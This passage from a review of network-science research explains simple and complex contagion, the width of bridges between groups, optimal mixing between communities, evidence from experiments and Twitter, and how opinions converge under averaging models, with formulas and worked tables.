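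| Adopting contacts | Simple contagion (β = 0.2) | Threshold of two | Threshold of two with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 1 | 1 |

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, stress that a threshold is the number of different people whose influence is needed, not the number of messages. A parent may catch a cold only after repeated exposure to a sick child, but the threshold is still one because one child is enough. If the threshold is two, ten appeals from the same friend don't meet it, because they all come from one person.

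The threshold for adoption can be a number or a share of a person's contacts, depending on the content. The credibility of an urban legend may depend only on how many people tell it, while willingness to stop littering may also depend on how many neighbours still litter. When the threshold is a share, contacts who have not adopted count against adoption, so people with many contacts are harder to persuade.

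### Which content follows which rule

Diseases and plain facts, such as a football score, are the standard examples of simple contagion. Centola and Macy class strikes, protest movements, risky migration, unproven technology and avant-garde fashion as complex contagions, and they give four reasons why people might wait for several contacts. Some behaviour, such as striking, is worthwhile only if others join in. Some innovations lack credibility until people see others use them. Doctors, for example, held back from new treatments until colleagues had tried them. People who wear unusual clothes can be shunned until enough others wear them. Excitement also builds when people gather in a crowd.

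The number of contacts needed depends on what people do with the content as well as on its subject. Hearing a rumour takes one contact, but believing it may take several. Centola and Macy think people need confirmation most when a story comes from someone socially distant. If so, the same rumour could be a simple contagion within a group and a complex one between groups.

*Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) summarises earlier research on social media, in which political hashtags seem to need reinforcement from several sources, while more ordinary content often spreads after one exposure. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether social norms need one contact or several to spread.

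### Why one long tie is not enough

Centola and Macy's argument can be illustrated with 100 people standing in a circle, numbered in order. Each has four contacts, the two nearest people on either side, and adopts once two of their contacts have adopted. If persons 1 and 2 have adopted, person 3 knows both and adopts. Person 4 knows 2 and 3 and adopts next, and so on round the circle. Suppose person 2 also has a tie to person 50. Under simple contagion, where one adopting contact is enough, this tie could start a second outbreak on the far side of the circle. With a threshold of two it doesn't, because person 50 has only one adopting contact.

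For the behaviour to reach person 50 by a shortcut, both 1 and 2 need ties to 50. It then stops there, because each of 50's neighbours has only one adopting contact. A third tie, from 2 to 51, lets it continue, because 51 now knows both 2 and 50. Once 50 and 51 have adopted, the behaviour spreads along the far side just as it did from 1 and 2, so the jump takes three ties, while a simple contagion needs only one.

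The number of ties in such a connection is the width of the bridge. Centola and Macy use "bridge" for the ties that lead from one neighbourhood to another, where a neighbourhood is a person together with that person's contacts. Person 3's neighbourhood on the ring consists of persons 1 to 5, and person 6's of persons 4 to 8. Persons 4 and 5 belong to both. The bridge is the set of ties from those two to the rest of person 6's neighbourhood, namely 4–6, 5–6 and 5–7, so its width is 3. If everyone on a ring has z contacts, the widest bridge has

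z(z + 2)/8

ties, and the narrowest bridge that can carry behaviour with a threshold of θ has

θ(θ + 1)/2.

The required width rises quickly, from 3 ties at a threshold of two to 6 at three and 10 at four.

With four contacts each and a threshold of two, both formulas give 3, so the behaviour needs every tie in the bridge to spread. Centola and Macy create long ties by rewiring, which detaches a local tie and reconnects it at random without changing anyone's number of contacts. If rewiring removes the tie between 5 and 6, behaviour arriving from 5's side stops there, since 6 and 7 each have only one adopting contact. It can still arrive from the other way round the ring, but a second gap would cut off everyone between the two gaps. With ten contacts each, the widest bridge has 15 ties and the behaviour needs only 3 of them, so some ties can be rewired without stopping the spread.

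Centola and Macy also simulated a grid of 40,000 people with eight contacts each, where behaviour can spread around a gap. At a threshold of two, a moderate amount of rewiring sped up the spread. But once about a tenth of the ties were random, the behaviour almost always died out before reaching 1% of the population. At a threshold of three, this happened once about 3% of the ties were random. In another simulation, they gave random ties half the weight of local ones, as if people trusted acquaintances half as much as friends. Content that needed only one close friend then spread like a complex contagion, because it took two acquaintances to replace a friend.

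Suppose that in the two-group model μ = 0.1, each member of B has two contacts in A, and 1% of A has adopted at random. A member of B has about a 2% chance of having at least one contact in A who has adopted, but only a 0.01% chance of having two. At the start, content that needs one contact can therefore spread to about 200 times as many members of B as content that needs two. The gap narrows as more of A adopts, which is one reason the best amount of mixing differs between the two kinds of content.

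*Complex contagions* (2022) notes that strong ties tend to form wide bridges because they cluster together, but that groups of peers on sites such as Facebook can also form wide bridges across long distances.

### An experiment with health buddies

Centola (2010) tested the argument on people in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, recruiting 1,528 participants from health websites for an online community. Each participant had an anonymous profile and six or eight "health buddies", whom they could not contact directly. The behaviour studied was registering for a health forum that only participants could enter. Whenever someone registered, each of their buddies received an invitation by email, so participants heard of the forum only through their buddies.

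Centola randomly assigned participants to either a clustered network, where a person's buddies had many buddies in common, or a random one, where they did not. The number of buddies per person was the same in both. He ran six pairs of networks, with 98 to 144 people in each network, started each from one randomly chosen seed and followed it for three weeks.

On average, 54% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38% in the random ones, and registration spread more than four times as fast. People were significantly more likely to register after a second email than after one. A third email had a smaller effect, and further emails made no significant difference, though few people received that many. Among those who registered, fewer than 15% of people who had received one email returned to the forum, compared with over 30% of those who had received two and 40% of those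 who had received three.

The comparison between networks is the strongest evidence, because random assignment rules out homophily as an explanation and simple contagion predicts the opposite result. The effect of the second email is weaker evidence, since more adopting contacts raise the chance of adoption under simple contagion too. Some participants must have needed only one adopting buddy, because each network began with a single seed and otherwise nobody would have registered. Registering was easy, and the buddies were strangers. Centola expected harder changes, such as dieting, to need more reinforcement, but the experiment did not test this.

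### When one contact is occasionally enough

Even rare adoption after one contact can reverse the conclusion about long ties. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2019), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, kept the threshold of two but let a person with a single adopting contact adopt with a small probability q at each time step. They proved that long ties then speed up the spread in a large network if q is large compared with 1/√n, where n is the number of people. For a million people, 1/√n is one in a thousand.

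The proof compares two networks in which people have four contacts on average. One is the ring described above, where the behaviour spreads by one person at each end per step and so takes n/2 steps to reach everyone. In the other, people keep the ties to their immediate neighbours, and random long ties replace the other two. The behaviour spreads slowly along this ring because the next person in line usually has only one adopting contact and waits about 1/q steps. But as the stretch of adopters grows, its long ties reach more people around the ring, and eventually two of them reach the same person, who then adopts at once.

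This happens sooner than one might expect, for the same reason that a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday. A stretch of L adopters has about 2L long ties, and the expected number of people who receive two of them is about 2L²/n. That number reaches 1 when L is a little below √n. The stretch takes on the order of √n/q steps to grow that long, and the behaviour then breaks out in many places. This is faster than n/2 steps only if q exceeds a small multiple of 1/√n.

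In a simulation with n = 1,000, the rewired network was faster once q exceeded 0.0074 per step. This is below 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, but the theorem gives only the rate at which the required probability shrinks as the network grows, not its exact value. The simulation also allowed any single contact to be enough, including a distant one, while the proof allows this only between immediate neighbours.

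The theorem also assumes that everyone keeps those neighbours. Without them, the adopters might never form a stretch long enough for two of its long ties to reach the same person. There must also be enough long ties, because moving far fewer than √n ties slows the spread by opening gaps in the ring before two long ties are likely to reach the same person. This early slowdown disappeared in simulations where any single contact could be enough for someone to adopt.

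Centola and Macy had also tried thresholds with a random element and still found that rewiring slowed complex contagion. One difference is that their adopters could drop the behaviour, so someone who adopted alone might give up before others joined. In Eckles and colleagues' model, adoption is permanent, and a single adopting contact gives a person a new chance to adopt at every step. Long ties still helped in a variation where adopters stopped influencing others after a while, but the model is a better fit for a product that people keep than for a habit that lapses.

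Eckles and colleagues then simulated the contagion on real networks from villages in China, India and Uganda and from American colleges on Facebook, with q = 0.05. Rewiring a tenth of the ties at random shortened the average time to reach 90% of people in every set of networks. Adding random ties also sped up the spread more than adding ties between people who already had a contact in common. In the Chinese villages, adding 10% more ties at random sped it up more than adding 25% more ties between people with a common contact. Lowering q to 0.001 did not change the direction of these results.

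Centola's experiment is hard to reconcile with this result, since single emails persuaded some people and the clustered networks still did better. The networks may have been too small for the result to apply, because it concerns large networks. The random networks also kept little of the local structure that the proof requires, and each buddy's registration produced only one email rather than a new chance of adoption at every step.

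### Bridges that work in one direction

*Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (Tschofenig and Guilbeault, 2025) shows that a bridge that carries complex contagion from one group to another may be unable to carry it back, even though every tie in it is mutual. Suppose the threshold is two, meaning that a person adopts a behaviour once at least two friends have. Ana and Ben belong to group A, and both are friends with Carl, who belongs to group B. If everyone in A adopts first, Carl has two adopting friends and adopts the behaviour too. If everyone in B adopts first, Carl is the only friend in B that Ana and Ben each have, so neither adopts.

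If Ana also befriends Dora, another member of B, she has two friends in B and the bridge works both ways. If Dora befriends Eve from group A instead, there are still three ties, but nobody in A has two friends in B, so the bridge still works in only one direction. The three-tie shortcut on the ring works both ways because person 2 is tied to both 50 and 51, just as Ana is tied to Carl and Dora.

At a threshold of θ contacts, the smallest one-way bridge has θ ties, all meeting at one person. The smallest two-way bridge has 2θ − 1 ties, because one tie can serve both directions. Ties formed at random are therefore likely to complete a one-way bridge first. The difference in size grows with the threshold, from one tie at a threshold of two (2 ties against 3) to four ties at a threshold of five (5 against 9).

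Tschofenig and Guilbeault also offer a proof that asymmetric arrangements outnumber symmetric ones, but it is less convincing. They count pairs of bridges, one in each direction, and call a pair asymmetric if the two bridges have no tie in common, even though such a pair still lets behaviour pass both ways.

Their simulations are better evidence. They started with two separate networks of 100 people each, set the threshold at three contacts, and added ties between the networks one at a time. When behaviour first became able to cross, it could usually do so in only one direction, and two-way bridges became the norm only after many more ties were added. Two-way bridges formed sooner when new ties joined people who already had a contact in common, but reliably so only when more than 60% of new ties were of that kind.

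Tschofenig and Guilbeault also simulated contagion on friendship networks from 86 American schools and on networks from 43 Indian villages. They used many different starting points and counted how often the behaviour spread in each direction along each tie. The imbalance between the two directions was greater at higher thresholds, and greatest on the longest ties. Some imbalance remained when people occasionally adopted below the threshold.

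As a broker, Carl can bring A's behaviour into B, but he cannot take B's behaviour to A by himself, because each of his friends in A sees only one adopter. Unequal group sizes can also make behaviour spread more easily in one direction. In the earlier example of ten minority and 90 majority members with ten ties each, a minority member has five majority contacts on average and a majority member has about 0.6 minority contacts. With a threshold of two, the majority's behaviour can easily reach the minority, but most majority members would never see two minority adopters.

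Tschofenig and Guilbeault also use thresholds to explain why moderately weak ties were the most likely to lead to jobs in the LinkedIn experiments. They suppose that job openings spread by at least a mild form of complex contagion, because people want to trust the source and the employer before they apply. Two people who share almost no contacts seldom get reinforcement from the people around them, while two who share nearly all their contacts get plenty but already hear the same news. Those who share a moderate number get some reinforcement and some new information. In simulations on the school, village and artificial networks, ties with a moderate number of shared contacts mattered most.

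A curve of the same shape is weak evidence for this explanation. The explanation also assumes that people need to hear job news from several contacts, although job news is the textbook example of a simple contagion, which needs only one. And it fits only one of the two LinkedIn measures of tie strength, since the weakest ties helped most when the team measured strength by messaging. A better test would be whether users were more likely to apply to an employer after several contacts had pointed them to it.

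### How to tell which rule applies

One test is to compare the share of people who adopt when one contact has adopted with the share who adopt when two have. Under simple contagion, each adopting contact independently passes on the content with probability β, so two contacts give an adoption rate of 1 − (1 − β)² = 2β − β², which is less than double the rate for one. This remains true if β differs from person to person. So if 2% of people adopt with one adopting contact and 6% with two, the content does not spread by simple contagion.

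A modest increase in adoption after a second contact does not prove that one contact is enough for everyone. If 40% of people need one contact and another 20% need two, the adoption rates are 40% and 60%. Simple contagion with β = 0.4 would give 40% and 64%, and the two patterns are hard to distinguish in practice. Eckles and colleagues collected rates from five earlier studies, on a mobile app, links shared on Facebook, Centola's forum, Twitter hashtags and invitations to join Facebook. Each additional adopting contact raised the rate less than fivefold. This rules out a strict threshold of two or more for everyone but is consistent with substantial reinforcement.

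Homophily can distort such comparisons, because people with many adopting contacts may adopt because they resemble those contacts, not because the contacts influence them. The study of the mobile app, which covered 27.4 million users of an instant messenger, compared people who were about equally likely to have adopting friends, and found that earlier methods had overestimated the influence of friends. Randomly assigning the number of adopting contacts each person sees would avoid the problem. The Facebook study of shared links, with 253 million users, randomised only whether people saw what their friends had shared, not how many friends had shared it.

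An experiment should also vary the number of contacts separately from the number of messages. In Centola's experiment, a second email always came from a second buddy, so the effect of a reminder would have looked the same as the effect of hearing from another person. Researchers could separate the two effects by sending some participants two messages from one contact and others one message from each of two contacts.

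Whether the contacts know each other may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. Centola and Macy cite a study of the blogging site LiveJournal in which people were more likely to join a community if their friends in it were also friends with one another. But in the study of 54 million Facebook invitation emails, the number of separate circles among a person's contacts explained joining better than the number of contacts did. If separate circles are more persuasive, a cross-group tie could add more influence than another tie within the group for someone who already has one adopting contact.

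Small samples can easily miss adoption after a single contact. In the simulation of 1,000 people, long ties began to help when the chance of such adoption was 0.74% per step. At that rate, a study that observes 100 people for one step, each with one adopting contact, has a 48% chance of seeing none of them adopt. Its data would then be consistent with a strict threshold, even though long ties would speed up the spread.

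## How much mixing between groups carries content furthest

Content that spreads by complex contagion needs enough ties within the group where it starts for members to see several adopters, and enough ties to the next group for some people there to see several adopters too. If the total number of ties is fixed, more ties within groups mean fewer between them. Nematzadeh, Ferrara and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Network Modularity for Information Diffusion*, worked out which division of ties carries such content furthest.

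### The model and its equation

They used the two-group model, with an average of 20 contacts per person and a mixing share of μ. People adopt once at least 40% of their contacts have adopted, and they never give the behaviour up. All the seeds are in group A, so seeds that make up 17% of the population make up 34% of A. The share of A that has adopted by the time the spread stops is

ρ_A = s_A + (1 − s_A) Σₖ p(k) Σₘ C(k, m) q_Aᵐ (1 − q_A)ᵏ⁻ᵐ,

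where m runs from 0.4k, rounded up, to k, and

q_A = (1 − μ) ρ_A + μ ρ_B.

The first term, s_A, is the share of A who are seeds. Everyone else in A, a share of 1 − s_A, adopts only if enough of their contacts do. The share of people with k contacts is p(k), and C(k, m) is the number of ways to pick m contacts out of k. The inner sum is the chance that at least 40% of a person's k contacts have adopted, if each has adopted with probability q_A. A fraction 1 − μ of the contacts are in A and have adopted with probability ρ_A, while the rest are in B and have adopted with probability ρ_B. The equation for B is the same with the letters exchanged and s_B = 0.

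Because ρ_A and ρ_B appear on both sides of the equations, one solves them by starting with the seeds and recalculating until the values stop changing. The result somewhat overestimates adoption, because the equations let two people each count as a reason for the other to adopt. Nematzadeh and colleagues also used a stricter version that avoids this, and its results closely matched their simulations of 131,056 people.

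### Too little mixing and too much

When seeds make up 10% of the population, the behaviour hardly spreads at any μ. At 13%, it can spread throughout A if μ is small, but it never spreads throughout B, because any μ large enough to carry it into B is too large for it to spread throughout A first. At 17%, it spreads throughout both groups, but only within a middle range of μ. The table shows why, using people who have exactly 20 contacts and adopt once at least eight of those contacts have.

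| Mixing share μ | Average number of seeds among an A member's contacts | Average number of A members among a B member's contacts | Result with 17% seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 | 0 | Only A fills |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 2 | Only A fills |
| 0.22 | 5.3 | 4.4 | Both fill |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 10 | Neither fills |

Under random mixing, adoption never spreads through all of A, because half of its members' ties lead to B, where nobody has adopted yet. If everyone in A did adopt, a member of B would have ten adopting contacts. If there are enough seeds to start the spread even under random mixing, both groups adopt fully at any μ from the lower limit up to random mixing.

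### Why 4.4 adopting contacts can be enough

By the stricter calculation, the behaviour needs the fewest seeds to fill both groups when μ is about 0.2175. A member of B with 20 contacts needs eight of them to have adopted, but has only about 4.4 adopting contacts on average even when all of A has adopted. The behaviour can still spread to B because ties form at random, and about 5% of B have eight or more contacts in A.

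These people adopt first and become adopting contacts for others in B. If everyone has exactly 20 contacts, the share of B that has adopted rises from 5% to 12%, 25%, 64% and then nearly everyone. At μ = 0.15, the average member of B has three adopting contacts, only 0.6% have at least eight, and the spread stalls below 1% of B. A small change in mixing can therefore determine whether the behaviour crosses at all.

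This arithmetic is only a rough guide. By this estimate, content could spread through B at a μ of about 0.18, which is lower than the stricter calculation allows, partly because the number of contacts varies in the full model. Someone with 21 contacts, for example, needs nine adopters among them instead of eight.

The best μ is close to the lowest value at which content can spread throughout B. Additional cross-group ties weaken the spread in A and aren't needed to fill B. Once A is full, the number of seeds it started with doesn't affect B, so this minimum μ hardly depends on the number of seeds.

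Nematzadeh and colleagues found that the best μ rises with the average number of contacts, so 0.2175 should not be read as a target for real networks. If members of B had 200 contacts and needed 80 of them to adopt first, each would have about 44 adopting contacts at μ = 0.2175, and almost nobody would reach 80 by chance. If people who follow hundreds of accounts do wait for 40% of their contacts, they would need more mixing than the people in the model, who have 20 contacts.

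### When most ties cross between the groups

Above μ = 0.5 the network is strictly heterophilous, and adoption can alternate between the groups. If every tie crosses (μ = 1) and 34% of A are seeds, a member of B has an average of 6.8 seeds among 20 contacts, as many as a member of A has when the groups are separate. The other members of A have no seeds among their contacts, so the first new adopters are in B. Their adoption leads more of A to adopt, which in turn leads more of B to adopt.

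The number of seeds needed to spread the behaviour throughout both groups rises with μ until about 0.45 and then falls. A strongly heterophilous network can therefore need fewer seeds than a randomly mixed one, though the number is lowest when roughly a quarter of ties cross between groups. If people adopt the behaviour only after more than half of their contacts have, this optimum disappears. The behaviour then needs many seeds, and it starts to spread only if the groups are almost completely separate or almost all ties cross. It reaches both groups only in the second case.

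### The fastest mixing share

*Network Modularity Controls the Speed of Information Diffusion* (Peng, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2020) examines how quickly the behaviour spreads. With ten contacts on average, an adoption threshold of 35% and seeds making up 10% of the population, the behaviour spreads through both groups when the mixing level μ is between about 0.13 and 0.24, and it spreads fastest at 0.17. At 0.13, group B hardly starts adopting until group A has finished. At 0.21, the two groups finish almost together, but adoption in A is so slow that the whole process takes longer. When seeds make up 20% of the population, more mixing always speeds up the spread, and random mixing is the fastest arrangement short of strict heterophily.

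The best amount of mixing also depends on how many people the behaviour has to reach. To reach 15% of the population from 10% seeds, complete separation is fastest, since A alone has enough people. This could apply to a petition that needs a fixed number of signatures by a deadline. To reach 99%, the best μ is again 0.17.

### Simple contagion has no such optimum

In the two-group model, separation does not help content spread when one adopting contact can be enough. Suppose everyone in A has adopted the content, μ is 0.01, and each adopting contact passes it on with probability 0.2. About 4% of people in B with 20 contacts adopt directly from A, and each of them exposes others in B. If people instead need eight adopting contacts out of 20, the chance that a given member of B has that many in A is about one in 90 billion. Simple contagion can therefore spread between groups at a level of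 mixing where complex contagion has practically no chance. Nematzadeh, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal modularity in complex contagion*, describe separate groups as only slowing simple contagion.

*Dynamics and Control of Diseases in Networks with Community Structure* (Salathé and Jones, 2010) simulated epidemics on real and artificial networks with strongly separated communities. In these networks, immunising people who bridged communities worked better than immunising those with the most contacts.

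The rule can fail when the groups also behave differently. *The impact of behavioral homophily and conformity on epidemic spreading in networks* (2026) models a population in which only some people take precautions and people tend to conform to the group they are in. As homophily rises from zero, careful people dominate more groups, which makes it harder for the disease to spread. When homophily rises further, careful people seldom meet careless ones and no longer protect them, so the disease spreads more easily again. If careful people are influential enough to sway mixed groups, increasing homophily makes the disease spread more easily from the start.

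### What hashtags and retweets show

The best-known evidence comes from Twitter hashtags. In *Virality Prediction and Community Structure in Social Networks*, Weng, Menczer and Ahn (2013) took a 10% sample of public tweets from about a month in 2012 and built a network of 595,460 users who followed each other. An algorithm divided the network into communities, sets of users with many ties among themselves. For each new hashtag, Weng and colleagues measured how concentrated the first 50 tweets were in a few communities.

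They compared the results with four simulations. In the first, anyone could adopt a hashtag with equal probability. In the second, hashtags spread along the network's ties by simple contagion. The third added reinforcement from several contacts, and in the fourth people preferred hashtags already used in their own community. Most hashtags were at least as concentrated as in the third or fourth simulation. The few that later became very popular were only as concentrated as in the simple contagion, and their users had seen about as few earlier tweets with the hashtag before adopting it as users in that simulation.

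This supports the idea that communities trap most content, but only weakly supports the idea of an optimal amount of mixing. Weng and colleagues studied one network, so they could not observe how hashtags would spread with a different amount of mixing. The hashtags that travelled furthest also looked like simple contagions, for which the model predicts no optimum. Weng and colleagues also counted homophily as part of complex contagion. A hashtag may stay in one community because only that community cares about the subject or speaks the language, even if nobody there needs several contacts to persuade them.

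Early spread across communities did help them predict popularity. Their method was about seven times as precise as random guessing at picking out the top 10% of hashtags by number of users, and over three times as precise as the same method without information on communities. However, the version without that information used only two facts about each hashtag, the number of early users and the number of their contacts who had not yet used it.

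Later tests with more information found that communities helped prediction less. Bora, Singh and colleagues (2015), in *On the Role of Conductance, Geography and Topology in Predicting Hashtag Virality*, studied 7.7 million users and tried to predict whether a hashtag with 1,500 tweets would reach 10,000. They left communities out because finding them in so large a network took too much computing, but they still made better predictions than Weng and colleagues' method, including on the earlier data. The network's structure still mattered, as one of their most useful measures was the change in conductance, which is roughly the share of ties from a hashtag's users that lead to people who have not used it.

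*Empirical Analysis of the Relation between Community Structure and Cascading Retweet Diffusion* (Tsugawa, 2019) examined 29 million retweets among 351,870 users of Japanese-language Twitter. Ties within communities carried about twice as many retweets on average as ties between them. But tweets first retweeted by someone in another community went on to get about 1.5 times as many further retweets as those first retweeted within their own. The ratio was still about 1.3 after Tsugawa controlled for the author's usual popularity, the tweet's content and other factors. However, information on communities did little to improve predictions that already used those factors. A smaller English-language dataset gave similar results.

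Crossing into another community may therefore be more a sign of broad appeal than a cause of popularity. Hashtags can also spread without the network's ties. *Infectivity enhances prediction of viral cascades in Twitter* argues that hashtags depend more on broadcasting than retweets do. If so, two communities may pick up the same hashtag from the same television programme.

Researchers may also see thresholds where none exist. Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues (2026), in *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions*, attribute such apparent thresholds to a statistical effect in which combined data show a pattern that is absent from, or reversed in, each part. For example, suppose each adopting contact persuades people with probability 0.02 in one community and 0.2 in another, so both have simple contagion. If 90% of the people with one adopting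 contact are in the first community and 90% of those with two are in the second, the combined adoption rates are about 4% and 33%. This jump looks like a threshold only because most people with two adopting contacts are in the more easily persuaded community.

### Fixed ties, equal groups and one threshold

No study has directly tested the model by varying the mixing between real groups and observing how far a behaviour spreads. The closest substitute is a set of simulations by Peng and colleagues, who rewired ties in seven real networks, including Twitter and Facebook pages, to change how separate the communities were. An intermediate amount of separation again generally gave the fastest wide spread, but the best amount differed between networks. The behaviour was simulated, and Peng and colleagues leave validation with real data to future work.

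The model also keeps all ties fixed while the behaviour spreads. In reality, someone who adopts a contentious behaviour may lose friends in the other group, which would lower μ just when ties between the groups are needed to spread it. Someone may also make new friends in the other group by joining a movement. Either change could shift the starting μ that carries the behaviour furthest.

Real groups also differ in how readily they adopt. *Drivers of social influence in the Twitter migration to Mastodon* estimated how many others each departing user would prompt to move at the start of the migration. The estimates for 44 communities ranged from 1 to 11.82. When groups differ this much, which group the content starts in may matter as much as the number of ties between groups.

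If one group is more susceptible than the other, mixing can even prevent a spread from starting. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) analyses harmful behaviour in an institution with two such groups, and finds that when people are influenced equally by their own group and the other, the less susceptible group dampens the more susceptible one and the behaviour dies out. In its numerical example, a cascade becomes possible once more than about 65% of influence comes from within people's own groups, and more homophily never makes the institution safer. This agrees with the part of the optimal-mixing result that says separation helps a behaviour get started, which is a separate matter from whether the behaviour then fills both groups.

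Groups may also differ in how many ties they have. Curato and Lillo (2016), in *Optimal information diffusion in stochastic block models*, let one group have denser ties than the other while keeping the overall average fixed. Depending on the conditions, content spread furthest in two separate groups, a dense core with a sparse periphery, or a strictly heterophilous network. The network that needed the fewest seeds was close to a core and periphery, with one very dense group tied to a much sparser one. The optimum near 0.2175 is thus the best among networks with equally dense groups, and an uneven network may do better. That optimum still exists when there are more groups, but not when every group has exactly the same number of seeds.

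### Who hears late

Content that eventually reaches everyone may still reach some groups too late to be useful, such as news of a job that has already been filled. In *Effects of higher-order interactions and homophily on information access inequality*, Laber, Dies and colleagues (2025) simulated how soon news reaches members of a majority of 7,500 people and a minority of 2,500. People met in pairs or in groups of three or four, which could represent private messages and group chats. The researchers varied how often these meetings mixed majority and minority members, and how the chance of hearing the news grew with the number of informed people present.

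Some simulations also included in-group bias, which made people more likely to pass news on to members of their own group. Additional informed people also had more effect on a listener if they belonged to the listener's group. The table shows which group first had 90% of its members informed.

| Meetings | Without in-group bias | With in-group bias |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly within groups | Majority | Majority |
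| Random | No difference | Majority |
| More mixed than chance | Minority | Majority |

One likely reason for the minority's advantage in the third row is that its members have more ties on average. If every tie joined a majority member to a minority member, the 2,500 minority members would average three times as many ties as the 7,500 majority members. Laber and colleagues point out that such a minority may be an elite rather than a disadvantaged group.

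Ranking everyone by when the news arrived and comparing the two groups' positions gives a measure of the gap. The largest possible distance was 5,000 places. With in-group bias, the distance was about 3,979 when meetings were mostly within groups and about 2,489 when they were random. Random mixing therefore doesn't give the groups equal access to news if people talk more readily to members of their own group.

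When meetings were mostly within groups, news that started in the minority also took longer to spread through the population than news that started in the majority. Laber and colleagues build on work by Wang, Varol and Eliassi-Rad and by Zappalà and colleagues, who studied networks made up only of pairs. In those networks too, homophily and in-group bias combined produced the greatest inequality.

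Mixing in meetings of one size can offset homophily in meetings of another. Inequality was lower when pairs were homophilous but larger groups mixed at random than when both were homophilous. Which size matters more depends on how the news spreads. When several informed people reinforced one another, homophily in groups of three and four did more harm than homophily in pairs. With in-group bias, heterophilous pairs reduced inequality more than heterophilous larger groups did. A platform that wanted to narrow the gap would therefore need to know whether news travels mainly through private messages or group chats.

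Laber and colleagues then ran the same simulations on nine sets of real interactions, from schools, a hospital, the US Congress and scientific publishing. In-group bias consistently produced the most inequality. At one high school, pupils tended to meet others of the same gender in small groups, while groups of five were more mixed. Without in-group bias, gender inequality at that school was low in most simulations, but it rose when additional informed people added little to the spread, because more of it then went through pairs.

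Among physicists and computer scientists, Laber and colleagues found less inequality between men and women than Zappalà and colleagues had. They attribute the difference to how the two teams handled researchers whose names did not clearly indicate a gender. Zappalà and colleagues left these researchers out, while Laber and colleagues kept them and assigned each a gender at random, based on how likely each gender was. Leaving people out removes real links from the network, but random labels can hide real differences, so the size of the gap remains uncertain.

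*Stronger together?* (2024) shows mathematically that when a minority is below a critical size, a stronger preference for its own members leaves them with fewer ties on average, because there are too few similar people to replace the outside contacts they give up. This happens however homophilous the majority is. Above the critical size, the minority can gain ties by turning inward, though its members still have less contact with outsiders, who may hear different news.

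## When contact brings opinions together

In the models of spread described so far, a person either adopts something or does not. Opinions can also shift by degrees, as when someone who opposes a new tax comes to find it tolerable after talking to friends. Researchers therefore often represent an opinion as a number. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) gives the European Social Survey's 0-to-10 scale as a familiar example. Theoretical models usually use a scale from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1.

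### The averaging model

The standard model of how contact changes these numbers is named after Morris DeGroot, a statistician who set it out in 1974. In each round, everyone takes on the average of their contacts' opinions from the round before. In the two-group model, a member of A has a share 1 − μ of their contacts in A and a share μ in B. If a and b are the two groups' average opinions, then

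aₜ₊₁ = (1 − μ) aₜ + μ bₜ

bₜ₊₁ = μ aₜ + (1 − μ) bₜ.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

aₜ₊₁ − bₜ₊₁ = (1 − 2μ)(aₜ − bₜ),

so each round multiplies the gap between the groups by 1 − 2μ.

| Mixing share μ | Share of the gap that survives a round | Rounds until 1% of the gap is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 228 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 44 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 21 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 7 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

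The first few cross-group ties make the most difference. Raising μ from 0.05 to 0.10 saves 23 rounds, while going from 0.25 to random mixing saves six. Above 0.5 the factor is negative, so the groups swap sides every round, and at μ = 1 they swap forever unless people also count their own previous opinion. If people give it half the weight, two groups whose ties all cross agree after one round.

In *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics* (2011), Golub and Jackson extended this reasoning to any number of groups. They proved that in a large and well-connected network, differences of opinion within each group practically vanish after one round, because everyone averages the opinions of many contacts and members of the same group have a similar mix of contacts. Nearly all the remaining disagreement is then between groups.

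The averaging rule may be a fair approximation even though people probably don't calculate averages. Golub and Jackson cite an experiment by Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri in which repeated averaging described how participants revised their beliefs better than more sophisticated rules did. They also cite evidence that people can avoid double-counting information when told where each piece came from, which the averaging rule doesn't allow for.

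### Consensus is slow where news is fast

Adding ties does not speed up averaging unless it changes the proportion of ties between groups. Golub and Jackson (2008) give the example of a person with nine friends of her own type and one of another in *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks*, an earlier version of the work. In this example, 10% of the influence on her comes from outside her group. If she has eighteen friends of her own type and two of another, the outside share is still 10%, and her group's opinions approach those of the others just as slowly as before.

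News that everyone passes to all their contacts travels along the shortest paths in the network. For n people with d contacts each, the average length of these paths is roughly log n / log d, which does not depend on homophily. The time to reach consensus does depend on homophily, but not on the number of contacts. It is roughly log n / log(1/h), where h is a measure of homophily that equals 1 − 2μ for two equal groups. The table applies both formulas to a million people.

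| | 200 contacts, μ = 0.05 | 200 contacts, μ = 0.25 | 400 contacts, μ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps for news to travel between two people | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Rounds to consensus | 131 | 20 | 131 |

The consensus times are accurate only to within a factor of two. They are longer than those in the first table because Golub and Jackson set a stricter standard, which requires opinions to be so close to agreement that even one person's influence has spread through the whole population.

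The result that homophily doesn't slow news applies to large networks in which the mixing share stays above some fixed minimum. News then needs only a few steps to spread because the number of people it can reach multiplies at each step, so a modest share of cross-group ties is enough. The result also assumes that everyone passes the news on. When Onnela and colleagues ran a simulation on telephone records in which people passed news on only some of the time, the news stalled at the edges of communities.

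Golub and Jackson suggest that if social networking software makes it easier to find people of one's own type, users may form more ties in total but a smaller share of them across groups. News would then travel faster, but opinions would take longer to converge. They also calculated how both processes would run on real friendship networks from more than 80 high schools, and the speeds depended on homophily much as predicted. They did not observe how opinions spread in those schools.

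### Spectral homophily

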